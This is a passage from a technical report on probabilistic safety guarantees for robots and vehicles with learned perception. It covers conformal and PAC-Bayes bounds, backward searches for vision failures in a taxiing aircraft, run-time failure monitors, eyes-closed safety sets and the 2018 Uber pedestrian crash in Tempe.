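| 3 | 3.6 to 4.1 m | 2.87 to 4.83 m | 2.87 to 4.03 m |

The occupied stretch shrinks from 1.86 to 1.16 metres and still contains the whole chair. It shrinks only because the three detections differ, so more images would not help if the detector returned the same box every time.

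The new room's score is no higher than the bound with a probability of at least 85%. In that case, the enlarged boxes cover every visible chair from every sampled position, so the intersection of a chair's boxes also covers the chair. The map therefore never shows a chair as free space. A safe planner keeps the robot inside free space and out of states from which a collision is unavoidable, so the robot doesn't collide. Collisions can happen only in rooms where the boxes fail, which are at most 15% of new rooms.

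The probability applies once per room, so it doesn't shrink with each image, as it would with a bound that holds for 99% of images. But a single bad image can ruin a run, because the filter never restores space it has removed from an obstacle. The proof also relies on stationary obstacles, a known robot state and the planner's model of the robot's motion. Dixit and colleagues can include random sensor errors by treating them as part of the room, with one fixed error for each position. They say errors that change over time at the same position are harder to include.

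### Results with the enlarged boxes

In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions. This is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3.6%, well below the guaranteed limit of 15%. One reason is that a box that fails to cover the chair in some view causes a collision only if the robot uses that view and then drives into the uncovered part. However, the robot reached its goal slightly less often than with the unprocessed detector.

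Dixit and colleagues also tested two planner settings, one of which gave ten times more weight than the other to the remaining distance to the goal. The comparison method averages errors over rooms and views.

| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | Rooms with part of a chair mapped as free | Rooms with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst view | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst view | 10 | 2% | 0% |
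| Average view | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average view | 10 | 64% | 2% |

The comparison method exceeded its 15% limit on mapping errors with both planners. The second planner took the robot further from the calibrated distribution of positions, but the collision rate fell from 14% to 2%. The table therefore doesn't support Dixit and colleagues' argument that a larger shift in position also leads to more collisions.

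Further training of the detector reduced the bound but left fewer rooms for calibration. With 200 rooms for training and 200 for calibration, the bound was 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of the test rooms. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the bound rose to 0.93 metres and the success rate fell to 76%. With so few calibration rooms, 99% confidence requires using the 94th smallest of the 100 scores, which is close to the worst case.

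The hardware test used a Unitree Go1 in 30 layouts of real chairs. With the boxes enlarged by 0.73 metres on each side, the robot was safe in 27 runs, or 90%. With the average-view bound of 0.02 metres, the map showed part of a chair as free in every run, and the robot collided in half of them. That difference is too large to be due to chance. The test is less conclusive about whether the method achieves the promised 85%, since 27 safe runs out of 30 are compatible with a true rate between 73% and 98%.

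Strictly, the guarantee did not cover these layouts, because they contained four to eight chairs and the calibration rooms had one to five. Each additional chair is another chance for the detector to fail. The good result suggests that the method tolerates some change, but the proof doesn't establish how much.

Enlarging each detected box by 0.73 metres on every side narrows the gap between two chairs by 1.46 metres. If the boxes originally fit the chairs exactly, any gap smaller than that closes, and a gap of 1.8 metres shrinks to 34 centimetres. Dixit and colleagues give a rounded figure of 40 centimetres for the narrow passages in their tests. A robot 40 centimetres wide would need at least 1.86 metres between the chairs, unless further images shrink the boxes. In a normal office, where people leave a metre or less between chairs, the robot would often have to take a long detour or give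 up.

### A bound on the whole policy

PAC-Bayes control bounds the collision rate of the complete robot instead of the error of its perception module. The robot draws its control policy at random from a set of candidates. Before training, the engineers give each candidate a starting probability, and training then raises the probabilities of those that work well. With confidence 1 − δ, the theorem of Majumdar and colleagues states that

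expected cost ≤ training cost + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

If a collision has a cost of 1 and a safe run has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the collision rate in new environments. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved the probabilities from their starting values. It penalizes fitting the policy too closely to the training environments.

In one example, Majumdar and colleagues simulate a ground robot that drives at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 cylinders. The robot has 50 candidate steering rules, each of which computes a turn from 20 distance readings. If all the rules start with the same probability and training puts all the probability on one, KL is ln 50, or 3.9. With 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the penalty is √(12.7/2,000), or 8 percentage points. Majumdar and colleagues use a sharper version of the formula for their final bounds and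 estimate the actual collision rates in 100,000 further environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate | Estimated actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | At most 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | At most 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | At most 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | At most 9.6% | 8.3% |

The additional environments hardly changed how well the robot drove, but they made the guarantee much tighter. After 100 environments, a version with freely adjustable steering weights collided less often, in about 7.5% of new environments, but its guarantee was weaker, at 22.4%.

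Majumdar and colleagues also flew a small drone through new obstacle layouts in a netted area. It succeeded in 18 of 20 flights (90%), compared with a guaranteed average success rate of 88.6%. The drone's distance readings came from a simulated depth sensor, so the flights did not test whether the guarantee holds with the errors of a real camera.

This approach requires running each policy in the training environments, usually in simulation, but nobody has to label the true position of every obstacle for a detector. The resulting bound applies only to the policy produced by training, whereas Dixit and colleagues can replace the planner and keep their bound, which is a considerable advantage for a modular robot.

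### Bounds on a single reading

Other methods calibrate individual sensor readings. Yang and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction to bound the error in the estimated state for controllers with noisy sensors. Such a bound can replace ε in the measurement-robust barrier condition. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how to extend such bounds to states without measurements. Engineers calibrate on a finite net of states and assume that the sensor's output and the estimate change gradually between them. A missed obstacle breaks this assumption, as it does for the bound by Dean and colleagues.

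*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction for an aircraft that taxis by camera. For each image, the perception module outputs a set of possible positions that contains the true position with a chosen probability. A safety filter then restricts the aircraft's actions based on this set.

The probability applies to each image separately. To guarantee an 85% probability for a whole run of 100 images without assuming that the errors are independent, an engineer has to divide the permitted 15% failure probability among them. That leaves 0.15% per image and requires at least 666 calibration images. The calibration images also have to resemble those the vehicle will see in use, which closed-loop distribution shift can prevent. The worst-view score avoids the problem of distribution shift, but it requires much more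 space around each obstacle.

### A bound on the next second of flight

A small fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in front of an obstacle, so it has to plan further ahead than a walking robot. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, with model predictive control. The aircraft has an 81-centimetre wingspan, a depth camera and a speed limit of 7 metres per second.

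Every tenth of a second, the learned policy proposes a path for the next 1.1 seconds. The controller uses the dynamics model to simulate 1,024 variations of this path with random disturbances, and counts how many come within 0.6 metres of an observed obstacle. From this sample it computes a 95% confidence upper limit on the probability of violating a constraint, then adjusts the path to keep this limit at or below 10%. A second learned network estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal, so that the controller doesn't choose a path that is safe for one second but leads into a dead end.

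| Test | Combined method | Learned policy alone | Predictive control with a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated rooms like those in training | 90% | 81% | 85% |
| The same rooms with a horizontal bar added | 76% | 46% | 76% |
| 10 real layouts | 80% | 40% | 40% |

The percentages are success rates. The networks had trained only among upright cylinders, so the horizontal bar was a new kind of obstacle. The learned policy alone lost almost half its successes there, while the combined method did as well as the map. On the real aircraft, 8 successes in 10 against 4 in 10 is encouraging, but the difference could be due to chance. A motion capture system supplied the aircraft's position and speed, so the flights did not test how well the method handles errors in the state estimate.

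The guarantee covers only the planned 1.1 seconds and the obstacles the camera has observed. Polevoy and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee safety for a whole flight. Nine stretches of 1.1 seconds with a 10% risk each would leave a 39% chance of completing a 10-second flight without a violation. The actual risk is usually lower, since the controller reduces it further where it can and replans before flying most of the path.

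They also tested the method on a model car, comparing the calculated limits with a new sample of simulated paths. The estimated risk exceeded the limit in only 0.34% of the planning steps. This confirms the calculation for the disturbances and network errors included in the model. The network errors are estimated using dropout, which involves randomly switching off parts of a network and measuring how much the output varies. Nobody has calibrated that estimate against real errors, which Polevoy and colleagues say is needed. The controller also uses the observed obstacle positions without allowing for errors in them, which a conformal bound on the depth readings would address.

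### What the 85% refers to

The probability in *Perceive With Confidence* applies to a room drawn at random from the same population as the calibration rooms. If 1,000 robots each enter a different room, the detector's boxes may fail in up to 150 of them. One robot entering the same room 1,000 times could finish every run safely or collide every time, because any furniture that causes detection errors is still there on each run. A long record of safe runs in one room is therefore weak evidence of safety in another.

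The figure applies to a single room the size of those used in calibration, 8 by 8 metres. A floor with 20 such rooms has more places where the detector can fail. If the rooms were independent, the probability that the boxes hold in all 20 would be only 4%. Engineers can calibrate on whole floors, but then each floor counts as one environment, so they need hundreds of floors. They can also reduce the permitted failure rate per room to 0.75%, which requires at least 133 calibration rooms and a much larger bound.

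Rooms from the same building are not independent samples of buildings, because they tend to have the same chairs, flooring and light. If an engineer calibrates a robot on 40 rooms in each of ten buildings and then deploys it in an eleventh, the effective sample size N is closer to 10 than to 400. With N = 10, the lowest failure rate she can guarantee is 1 in 11.

Simulation can provide hundreds of rooms and thousands of views, but the guarantee then applies only to simulated rooms. Dixit and colleagues chose models of real furniture so that the detector would perform similarly on the robot. Their rooms contained only chairs, so the calibration does not cover glass partitions. The scores also exclude any errors a depth camera makes on black or shiny objects, unless the simulation reproduces them.

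The guarantee also does not cover people. If someone walks into space that the filter has already marked as free, the map still shows it as free, even when the detector puts a correct box around the person. Dixit and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work.

### When the new place comes from a different population

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that conformal guarantees "collapse" once the environment differs from the calibration data. Robust conformal prediction raises the bound to allow for a limited difference. One version allows every score to grow by a set amount and a set share of environments to change completely. Suppose the scores in a new building could be up to 10 centimetres higher and 5% of its rooms could be unlike anything in the calibration set. To keep the average guarantee of 85%, the engineer takes the calibration score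 for 90% coverage, the 361st smallest of 400, and adds 10 centimetres. If 15% of the rooms could be unlike the calibration set, no finite bound is enough.

The engineer has to choose these two limits before seeing the building, so robust methods still rely on an assumption about how much has changed, even though they no longer assume that nothing has.

Majumdar and colleagues extend PAC-Bayes control in a similar way. In their test, the average obstacle radius was 11 centimetres larger than in training. With 5,000 training environments, the method guaranteed a collision rate of at most 19.7% in the changed environments, compared with 7.0% in unchanged ones. The actual rate in the changed environments was about 8%. They knew the size of the change because they had generated both sets of obstacles. They measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the method gives no guarantee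 if the new environment contains something that never occurs in training, because the divergence is then infinite.

Rahaman and colleagues try to make the allowance smaller by observing part of the change. Their method addresses moving agents, such as pedestrians, whose behaviour depends on a measurable condition like traffic density. A generative network produces synthetic examples for the density the robot currently observes, and the software calibrates on those. The robust correction then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic examples and reality. In simulation, this kept the robot safe under several kinds of shift, while a method with a fixed calibration set had more safety violations. The method depends on choosing the right condition to observe, and traffic density would not help with a detector that fails on glass.

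*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested an image classifier in 100 environments, each with a different mixture of known groups. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its target coverage in some of them. A bound based on the worst group met the target everywhere but was far too cautious, and three adaptive methods met it with less excess coverage. The equivalent for a robot would be a bound that adapts to the proportion of offices, homes and warehouses the robot enters. This would not address new groups, such as greenhouses.

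Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the bound during operation, raising it after errors and lowering it after a run of good predictions. Rahaman and colleagues point out that it guarantees only the average error rate over time. A robot could meet a 95% target over a day even if all its errors occurred within the same few minutes. The method also requires feedback on which predictions were wrong. A robot that predicts a pedestrian's position one second ahead can check the prediction a second later, but a robot with one depth camera may not detect that it missed a glass door until it hits the door.

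### From 85% to public use

Under an 85% guarantee, a delivery robot that enters 50 new rooms a day could have a detection failure in seven or eight of them. The simulated tests suggest that most of these failures would not cause a collision, but the guarantee doesn't cover this. If the permitted failure rate were 0.1%, the robot could have a detection failure about once every 20 days.

Reaching 0.1% with 99% confidence takes 4,603 environments, which is feasible in simulation. Keeping the bound small is harder, because with that number of environments the bound is the worst score among them. A single missed chair could raise it to several metres, as the missed glass partition did with ε.

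A guarantee of a low failure rate also tolerates only small differences between simulation and reality. If 1% of real rooms contain something missing from the simulation that makes the detector fail, a guarantee of 85% success becomes 84%. With a guarantee of 99.9%, the same 1% raises failures to about eleven times the guaranteed rate.

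## Finding dangerous perception failures in tests and during operation

Engineers cannot tell from a bound on the failure rate which images will cause an accident, and looking for the largest perception errors on test images may not reveal them either. Chakraborty and colleagues looked for such errors in TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position on the runway, and then simulated the aircraft from individual starting states. The aircraft stayed on the runway from one state with a large error but drove off it from another with a small error. The mismatch remained when they changed the threshold for a "large" error.

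The harm from a perception error depends on how it moves the aircraft and how the system reads the images that follow. A large error does little harm if the system reads the next images correctly or if the error steers the aircraft back towards the centreline, but even a small error can take the aircraft off the runway if it persists near the edge.

Engineers can instead simulate whole runs and record which ones end off the runway. This tests the outcome that matters, but it finds rare failures slowly. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random runs to find one in which TaxiNet mistook a side marking for the centreline. At that rate, 100 runs have a 50% chance of missing the failure, and engineers need about 430 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. For a failure that occurs in one run in 10,000, they need 30,000 runs for the same chance. At 6 seconds of computing per run, that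 takes about two days for one runway in one kind of light.

### Searching backwards from the runway edge

Chakraborty and Bansal instead use a Hamilton-Jacobi computation like the one behind the safety envelope, but they replace the best possible command in each state with the command that the vision controller actually gives, including its mistakes. The result is the set of starting states from which this controller will take the aircraft off the runway.

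A grid of about a million states covers part of the runway. It uses 101 values each for the distance from the centreline (22 centimetres apart), the distance along the runway (1.5 metres apart) and the heading (about half a degree apart). At each state, a flight simulator renders the view from the wing camera, TaxiNet estimates the position and heading from that image, and the steering law gives the turn rate. The computer then works backwards from the runway edge to find every state that leads there, and collects the images rendered at those states.

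The method renders each image only once. If the aircraft moves to a neighbouring state whose outcome is already known, the method reuses that outcome instead of simulating the rest of the run. The whole search took 6.5 hours, while a separate run from each of the million states would take about 70 days. However, the method computes the controller's commands only at the grid points, so it can miss a failure that occurs only between them.

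Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the set for perfect perception. Some states lie in both sets because an aircraft near the edge that points outwards cannot turn in time, even with perfect perception. Only the remaining states in the first set are failures of the vision system.

### What the search found

The aircraft left the runway from more states to the right of the centreline than to the left. Chakraborty and Bansal trace this to the camera on the right wing, which has a wider view of the runway when the aircraft is on the left.

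The set was also unusually large for an aircraft 110 metres along the runway, which led the researchers to suspect the side marking. To confirm the cause, they covered the marking in the images with a runway-coloured patch, and the aircraft completed its run. It also succeeded from the same state at night, when the marking was too dark to mislead the network. When they varied only the brightness of the marking in the night image, the error in the estimated position shrank as the marking got dimmer.

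At 190 metres, an aircraft near the left edge went off the runway at night but not in the morning, because TaxiNet could not detect the centreline in the dark. An average score for each time of day would have hidden both this failure and the places where night was better.

In their 2024 extension, Chakraborty and colleagues added the time of day (morning, evening or night) and the cloud cover (clear or overcast) as variables. They also replaced the grid solution with DeepReach and trained one network for each of five runways. The computation took about 15 hours, compared with 19 for a grid. They expect the time saving to grow for vehicles described by more variables.

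Cloud had little effect on the runway examined in detail. TaxiNet shrinks and smooths each image before using it, which removes most of the difference in colour. The aircraft's own shadow in the evening also had little effect.

These computations cover only the next 10 seconds, during which the aircraft travels 50 metres. A slow drift that takes longer to reach the edge therefore counts as safe. The constant heading errors discussed earlier produce this kind of drift.

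The 2022 study also applied the grid method to an indoor robot. The search covered 24 million states in 6.5 days, while separate runs would have taken an estimated 30 years. Besides the failures involving the glass door and the misread wall, the search showed that the robot tried to drive through gaps too narrow for its 40-centimetre body and often failed in narrow passages that were wide enough. The search relied on a scan of the building, so engineers can use it to find weaknesses before deployment but not to check unscanned buildings.

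### Verification with generated images

Katz and colleagues set out to prove that TaxiNet keeps the aircraft on the runway. A proof has to cover every image the camera could take, and nobody can define all images that look like a runway. They therefore trained a generative network to produce such images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. The network outputs a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, the format that TaxiNet uses.

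Joined together, the two networks turn four numbers into a steering command. With so few inputs, existing verification software can compute the range of outputs for a given range of inputs. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the lowest and highest possible steering angles and then every cell the aircraft could reach next. If no sequence of these steps leads off the runway, the starting cell is proven safe.

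A proof covers every state in a cell, whereas the simulator search checks only grid points. But the computed ranges are wider than the true ones, so a cell without a proof may still be safe. The proofs guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of the right heading, it reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and remains there.

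The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not necessarily contradict the failure at the side marking. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch that starts about 300 metres down the runway. The marking failure happened at 110 metres, which is outside that stretch if both teams measured from the same end.

To check the generator, Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest image it could produce. The worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is good evidence that the generator covers its training images, but the check cannot reveal an object that those images never showed. They left other weather and times of day to future work. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists further simplifications that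 made the proof feasible, including reducing each 200 by 360 pixel colour image from 216,000 numbers to 128.

### A monitor trained on failures

The search takes hours, so an aircraft cannot repeat it while taxiing. Chakraborty and colleagues used its results to train a run-time monitor, which predicts during operation whether the perception output can be trusted. The monitor is a classifier that takes the same camera image as TaxiNet as input. They labeled its training images automatically, as failures if they came from states inside the computed set and as safe otherwise.

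The classifier was trained on 240,000 images from three runways, taken in the morning and at night under clear and overcast skies. For each new image, it outputs a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers meaning a failure is more likely.

Chakraborty and colleagues set the monitor's alarm threshold with conformal prediction, using only calibration images labelled as failures. They chose this over the usual 0.5 because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. With 1,000 failure images and a required detection rate of 99.5%, for example, the threshold would be the classifier's fifth-lowest output, and only four failures would fall below it. Their actual threshold was 0.019, so the monitor raises an alarm unless the classifier is almost certain that the image is safe.

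They tested the monitor in the evening, a time of day absent from the training and calibration images, and two of the five runways were also new. The first figure in each pair is for clear skies and the second for overcast skies.

| Runway | Used in training | Failures detected | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 99.5%, 98.3% | 90.5%, 94.8% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 99.9%, 99.8% | 94.3%, 97.9% |
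| Eielson | Yes | 99.2%, 98.7% | 98.8%, 98.9% |
| Newark | No | 98.1%, 98.8% | 89.0%, 91.1% |
| San Francisco | No | 99.9%, 99.9% | 72.3%, 70.1% |

The average detection rate was 99.2%, slightly below the target. The guarantee did not apply because the test images came from a different population than the calibration images. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would have missed 2% of the failures instead of 0.8%, but misclassified 5.7% of all images instead of 10.2%. In San Francisco, nearly all the mistakes were false alarms, which occurred on more than a quarter of the images.

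Chakraborty and colleagues compared their monitor with others that look for signs of a perception error. One was trained on images labelled by the size of TaxiNet's error, so it had the mismatch described at the start of this section. Another used an ensemble of five versions of TaxiNet and raised an alarm when their outputs disagreed. The outputs agreed but were wrong in some states near the left edge, and disagreed in the middle of the runway, where the aircraft was safe. SCOD, the uncertainty score used in ATOM-CBF, did better than these two but missed many failures on the left side.

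The comparison gives maps and example runs but no detection rates for the other monitors, so the size of the advantage is unknown. An earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), reached the same conclusion from similar maps. One practical advantage of the ensemble and SCOD is that they need no simulator to work out which images lead to an accident.

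### Fallback controllers and retraining

When the monitor raises an alarm, a fallback controller takes over. One of the two that Chakraborty and colleagues tried keeps the steering law but replaces TaxiNet's estimates with noisy position and heading readings, such as a satellite receiver might supply. This made the set of dangerous starting states much smaller, because the readings do not share the errors in the camera-based estimates. However, a vehicle indoors often has no satellite signal.

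The other fallback reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second for every image that triggers an alarm. The normal controller resumes when the monitor classifies an image as safe. This fallback reduced the share of dangerous starting states by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%. No monitor could help in some of the remaining states, because the aircraft is already too close to the edge.

The monitor and controller together process 25 images per second, and at that rate the aircraft brakes so gently that it needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop from 5 metres per second, even with an uninterrupted alarm. The model also lets the aircraft turn as quickly at low speed as at high speed, so slowing down tightens its curve. When a real aircraft slows down on its wheels, its turn rate falls too and its curve stays the same, so the 42% may overstate the benefit.

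Chakraborty and colleagues also used the failures to improve TaxiNet. They added images of failures on the Grant County runway to the original training data, labelled them with the true position and heading, and trained the network further. The set of dangerous states shrank by 20%. On the Atlanta runway, the average prediction error fell by 10% over 125 random runs.

Retraining removes the cause of a failure, whereas a fallback only limits the consequences. But retraining can introduce new failures. In some states on the Atlanta runway, the retrained network did worse than the original, and the aircraft still failed where another runway joined from the right. Engineers would therefore have to repeat the search for failures after each round of training. They would also have to retrain the monitor, because its labels describe the old network's failures.

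### Monitors for unfamiliar input

A monitor can also work without examples of failures, by checking whether an image resembles the training data. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, applied this to a robot that navigates with a camera. Its neural network let it drive 50% faster than a cautious baseline in familiar kinds of environments. When the environment was unfamiliar, the robot returned to the cautious behaviour and collected images for further training.

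Their detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) explains that an autoencoder trained only on familiar images tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The software treats an image as novel if the difference between the original and the rebuilt version exceeds a threshold. The paper calls this basic method "naive" and proposes a more elaborate one that it reports to be much more powerful.

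However, unfamiliar images are not always dangerous. A robot may drive safely over a carpet it has never seen, and a novelty alarm there would slow it down unnecessarily. Familiar-looking images can also mislead a network. The side marking is a normal part of a well-lit runway, so an image that contains it may not look unusual.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that checking inputs, such as camera images, and outputs one at a time can miss failures caused by several related errors during a run. It presents Sentinel, a monitor with two parts. One detects when the robot's planned actions contradict each other over time, for example when the robot keeps changing which side of a pillar it plans to pass on. The other gives video of the robot to a vision-language model (a model that processes both images and text) and asks it whether the robot is making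 progress.

Recent studies have tested such monitors on robot arms. *RoboMonitor* (2026) tracks the progress of a task and starts a prepared recovery when something goes wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses signals inside the robot's neural network to detect failures.

| Monitor | Task | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
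| RoboMonitor | Sorting tools in simulation | 11 of 12 | None in 40 trials |
| RoboMonitor | Packing reels on a real robot | 15 of 18 | None in 40 trials |
| Sparse internal features | Stove task on a real robot | 8 of 11 | 1 in 8 successful attempts |

The samples are small, so detecting 15 of 18 failures is compatible with a true detection rate between 59% and 96%, and detecting 8 of 11 with a rate between 39% and 94%. The monitor that reads internal signals did better in simulation, where one version caught 84% of 77 failures. On the stove task, it typically raised the alarm two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt.

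These results transfer only partly to navigation, because a robot arm can often pause after an alarm and try again. RoboMonitor also needs up to 200 milliseconds for each set of observations, so a correct alarm may come too late for a fast drone.

### Correcting the output instead of raising an alarm

The inverse perception contract by Miao and colleagues continuously corrects the perception module's output before it reaches the original controller, rather than handing control to a second controller. In the driving tests described earlier, this correction made most of the dangerous scenarios safe.

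The software looks for the riskiest possible state. For each state, it divides a fixed weight by the distance to each kind of danger, and the largest result is the state's risk. Suppose the car could be half a metre from leaving its lane and 10 metres from hitting the car ahead. With a weight of 0.4 for both dangers, the risk is 0.8 for leaving the lane and 0.04 for hitting the other car. The controller therefore responds as if the car were close to the edge of its lane.

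When the set of possible states is small, its riskiest state is close to the original estimate, so the correction changes little. In one clear-weather run, the corrected steering mostly matched the steering with perfect perception. It briefly became much stronger when the road curved slightly more and the set grew. A monitor with a single threshold could only have done nothing or taken over completely.

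The published risk formula gives no weight to speed, so two states with the same gap to the car ahead count as equally risky even if the gap is closing much faster in one of them. When the learned set does not contain the true state, no alarm triggers a fallback.

### Moving on without perception

A vehicle still has to act when its sensors become unreliable. In *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020) compute the states from which a vehicle can avoid a moving obstacle even if it never detects that obstacle again.

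A car that can see a cat may plan to drive through a place the cat could reach, because it can still change course if the cat goes there. If it loses sight of the cat, it has to avoid every place the cat could be. The computation therefore has two stages. The software first works out all the positions the obstacle could reach at each moment after the last sighting, a region that grows with time. It then finds the states from which the vehicle can stay outside this region. Both stages use Hamilton-Jacobi equations, which the computer solves in advance, so during the drive it only has to look up the stored result, which takes milliseconds.

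The vehicle must stay inside this eyes-closed safe set while its sensors still work, since it may be too late to enter the set after they fail. The set is smaller than the ordinary safe set, which assumes that the vehicle will keep seeing the obstacle and can react to it, so the vehicle has to keep a greater distance from moving obstacles.

In their example, a simulated car has to avoid another car for 5 seconds. The controlled car can drive at up to 4 units of distance per second and the other at up to 3. Because the controlled car is faster, it can escape from almost every state. It cannot escape if the cars already touch, or if it is heading for the other car and cannot turn away in time.

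A slower vehicle is much worse off. Suppose a TurtleBot loses sight of a person 4 metres away who can walk at 1.4 metres per second. Even if the robot is already driving directly away at its top speed of 0.6 metres per second, the region where the person could be reaches it after 5 seconds. It would need to start 8 metres away to be safe for 10 seconds. In open space, no starting distance keeps it safe indefinitely.

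Stopping would make this worse in the model, because the person could reach the robot in less than 3 seconds. Real people usually avoid a stationary robot, so stopping is often sensible indoors at low speed. But on a runway or a busy road, other vehicles may be unable to avoid a stopped vehicle in time. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a drone needs some estimate of its position to hover in place.

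Laine and colleagues assume that the vehicle always knows its own state and notices immediately when it loses sight of the obstacle. TaxiNet would need a second sensor to meet the first assumption, because the camera is its only source of position. The second assumption depends on how quickly the monitor detects the loss. If detection takes one second, the person in the example can walk 1.4 metres before the robot responds. The fallback never starts if the monitor doesn't raise an alarm.

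### Failures missing from the training data

A monitor trained on known failures may miss new ones. Chakraborty and colleagues tested their monitor on a runway with yellow lines that confused TaxiNet. None of the training runways had such lines, and the monitor detected the resulting failures poorly.

The high detection rates on new runways are weak evidence that a monitor can detect failures with rare causes, such as an unusual marking. An aircraft close to the edge is in danger on every runway, so a monitor can detect many failures just by recognising the edge. A more demanding test would remove one known cause of failure from the training data and measure how often the monitor detects failures with that cause.

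Engineers can add a novelty detector to catch failures they have not seen. If the detector and the existing monitor each miss 10% of failures independently, both miss only 1%. But if each also raises false alarms in 5% of runs, nearly 10% of runs will have a false alarm. The real miss rate may also be higher than 1%, because both monitors may use the same camera and miss the same glass door.

Recalibrating TaxiNet's monitor on the new runways raised its average detection rate to 99.5%, but the share of correctly classified images fell to 87.3%. The recalibration required images from those runways that were already labelled as failures. For a building no one has scanned, such labels do not exist until a robot has driven there and failed on some runs.

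## Perception failures and safety envelopes in road vehicles

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own driving system, which was in control while an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and lit by street lamps. The pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across the road from left to right, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second), the speed limit.

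### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car had a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras. The NTSB used the car's recorded data to reconstruct how the system classified the pedestrian and predicted her path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
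| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, holds back braking for 1 second |
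| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The car slowed slightly in the last few seconds before it hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was usually to travel along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Speed can't be calculated from a single position, so after each change the system had to start again as if the pedestrian had just appeared.

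Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, about two lane widths on this road. The recorded positions would have shown this movement clearly if the software had kept using them. Even when the class briefly stayed the same, the software assumed a goal along the road, but the pedestrian was crossing it.

### Perception error and design decisions

The perception error in Tempe was misclassification. The sensors detected the pedestrian and the system tracked her until the impact, but it kept changing her classification and never classified her as a pedestrian. The system reported no sensor faults during the trip.

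Several decisions by Uber's engineers turned this error into a collision. The software dropped an object's history when its class changed. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from a person's measured speed if it consistently classed them as a pedestrian. A planner that kept the positions and ignored the labels could have detected the danger despite the error.

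The delayed braking was also a design decision. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking of more than 5 metres per second squared within a second. In an emergency, the system held back braking for 1 second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that the delay was meant to keep false alarms from causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. If braking within the two limits still could not prevent a collision after that second, the system did not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

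Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it detected the emergency. It would have needed about 27 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate immediately would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 miles per hour. But removing the one-second delay alone would have helped little, because the second limit allowed braking to build up only gradually and the car would still have hit her at more than 30 miles per hour.

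An earlier correct prediction would have helped much more. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either of Uber's limits.

Harder braking might also have saved her at a later moment. Volvo simulated the SUV's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, it would have avoided the collision because the slower car would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Volvo and Uber had considered the system incompatible with Uber's automated driving system, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and partly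 because the brakes could not give one system's commands priority over the other's.

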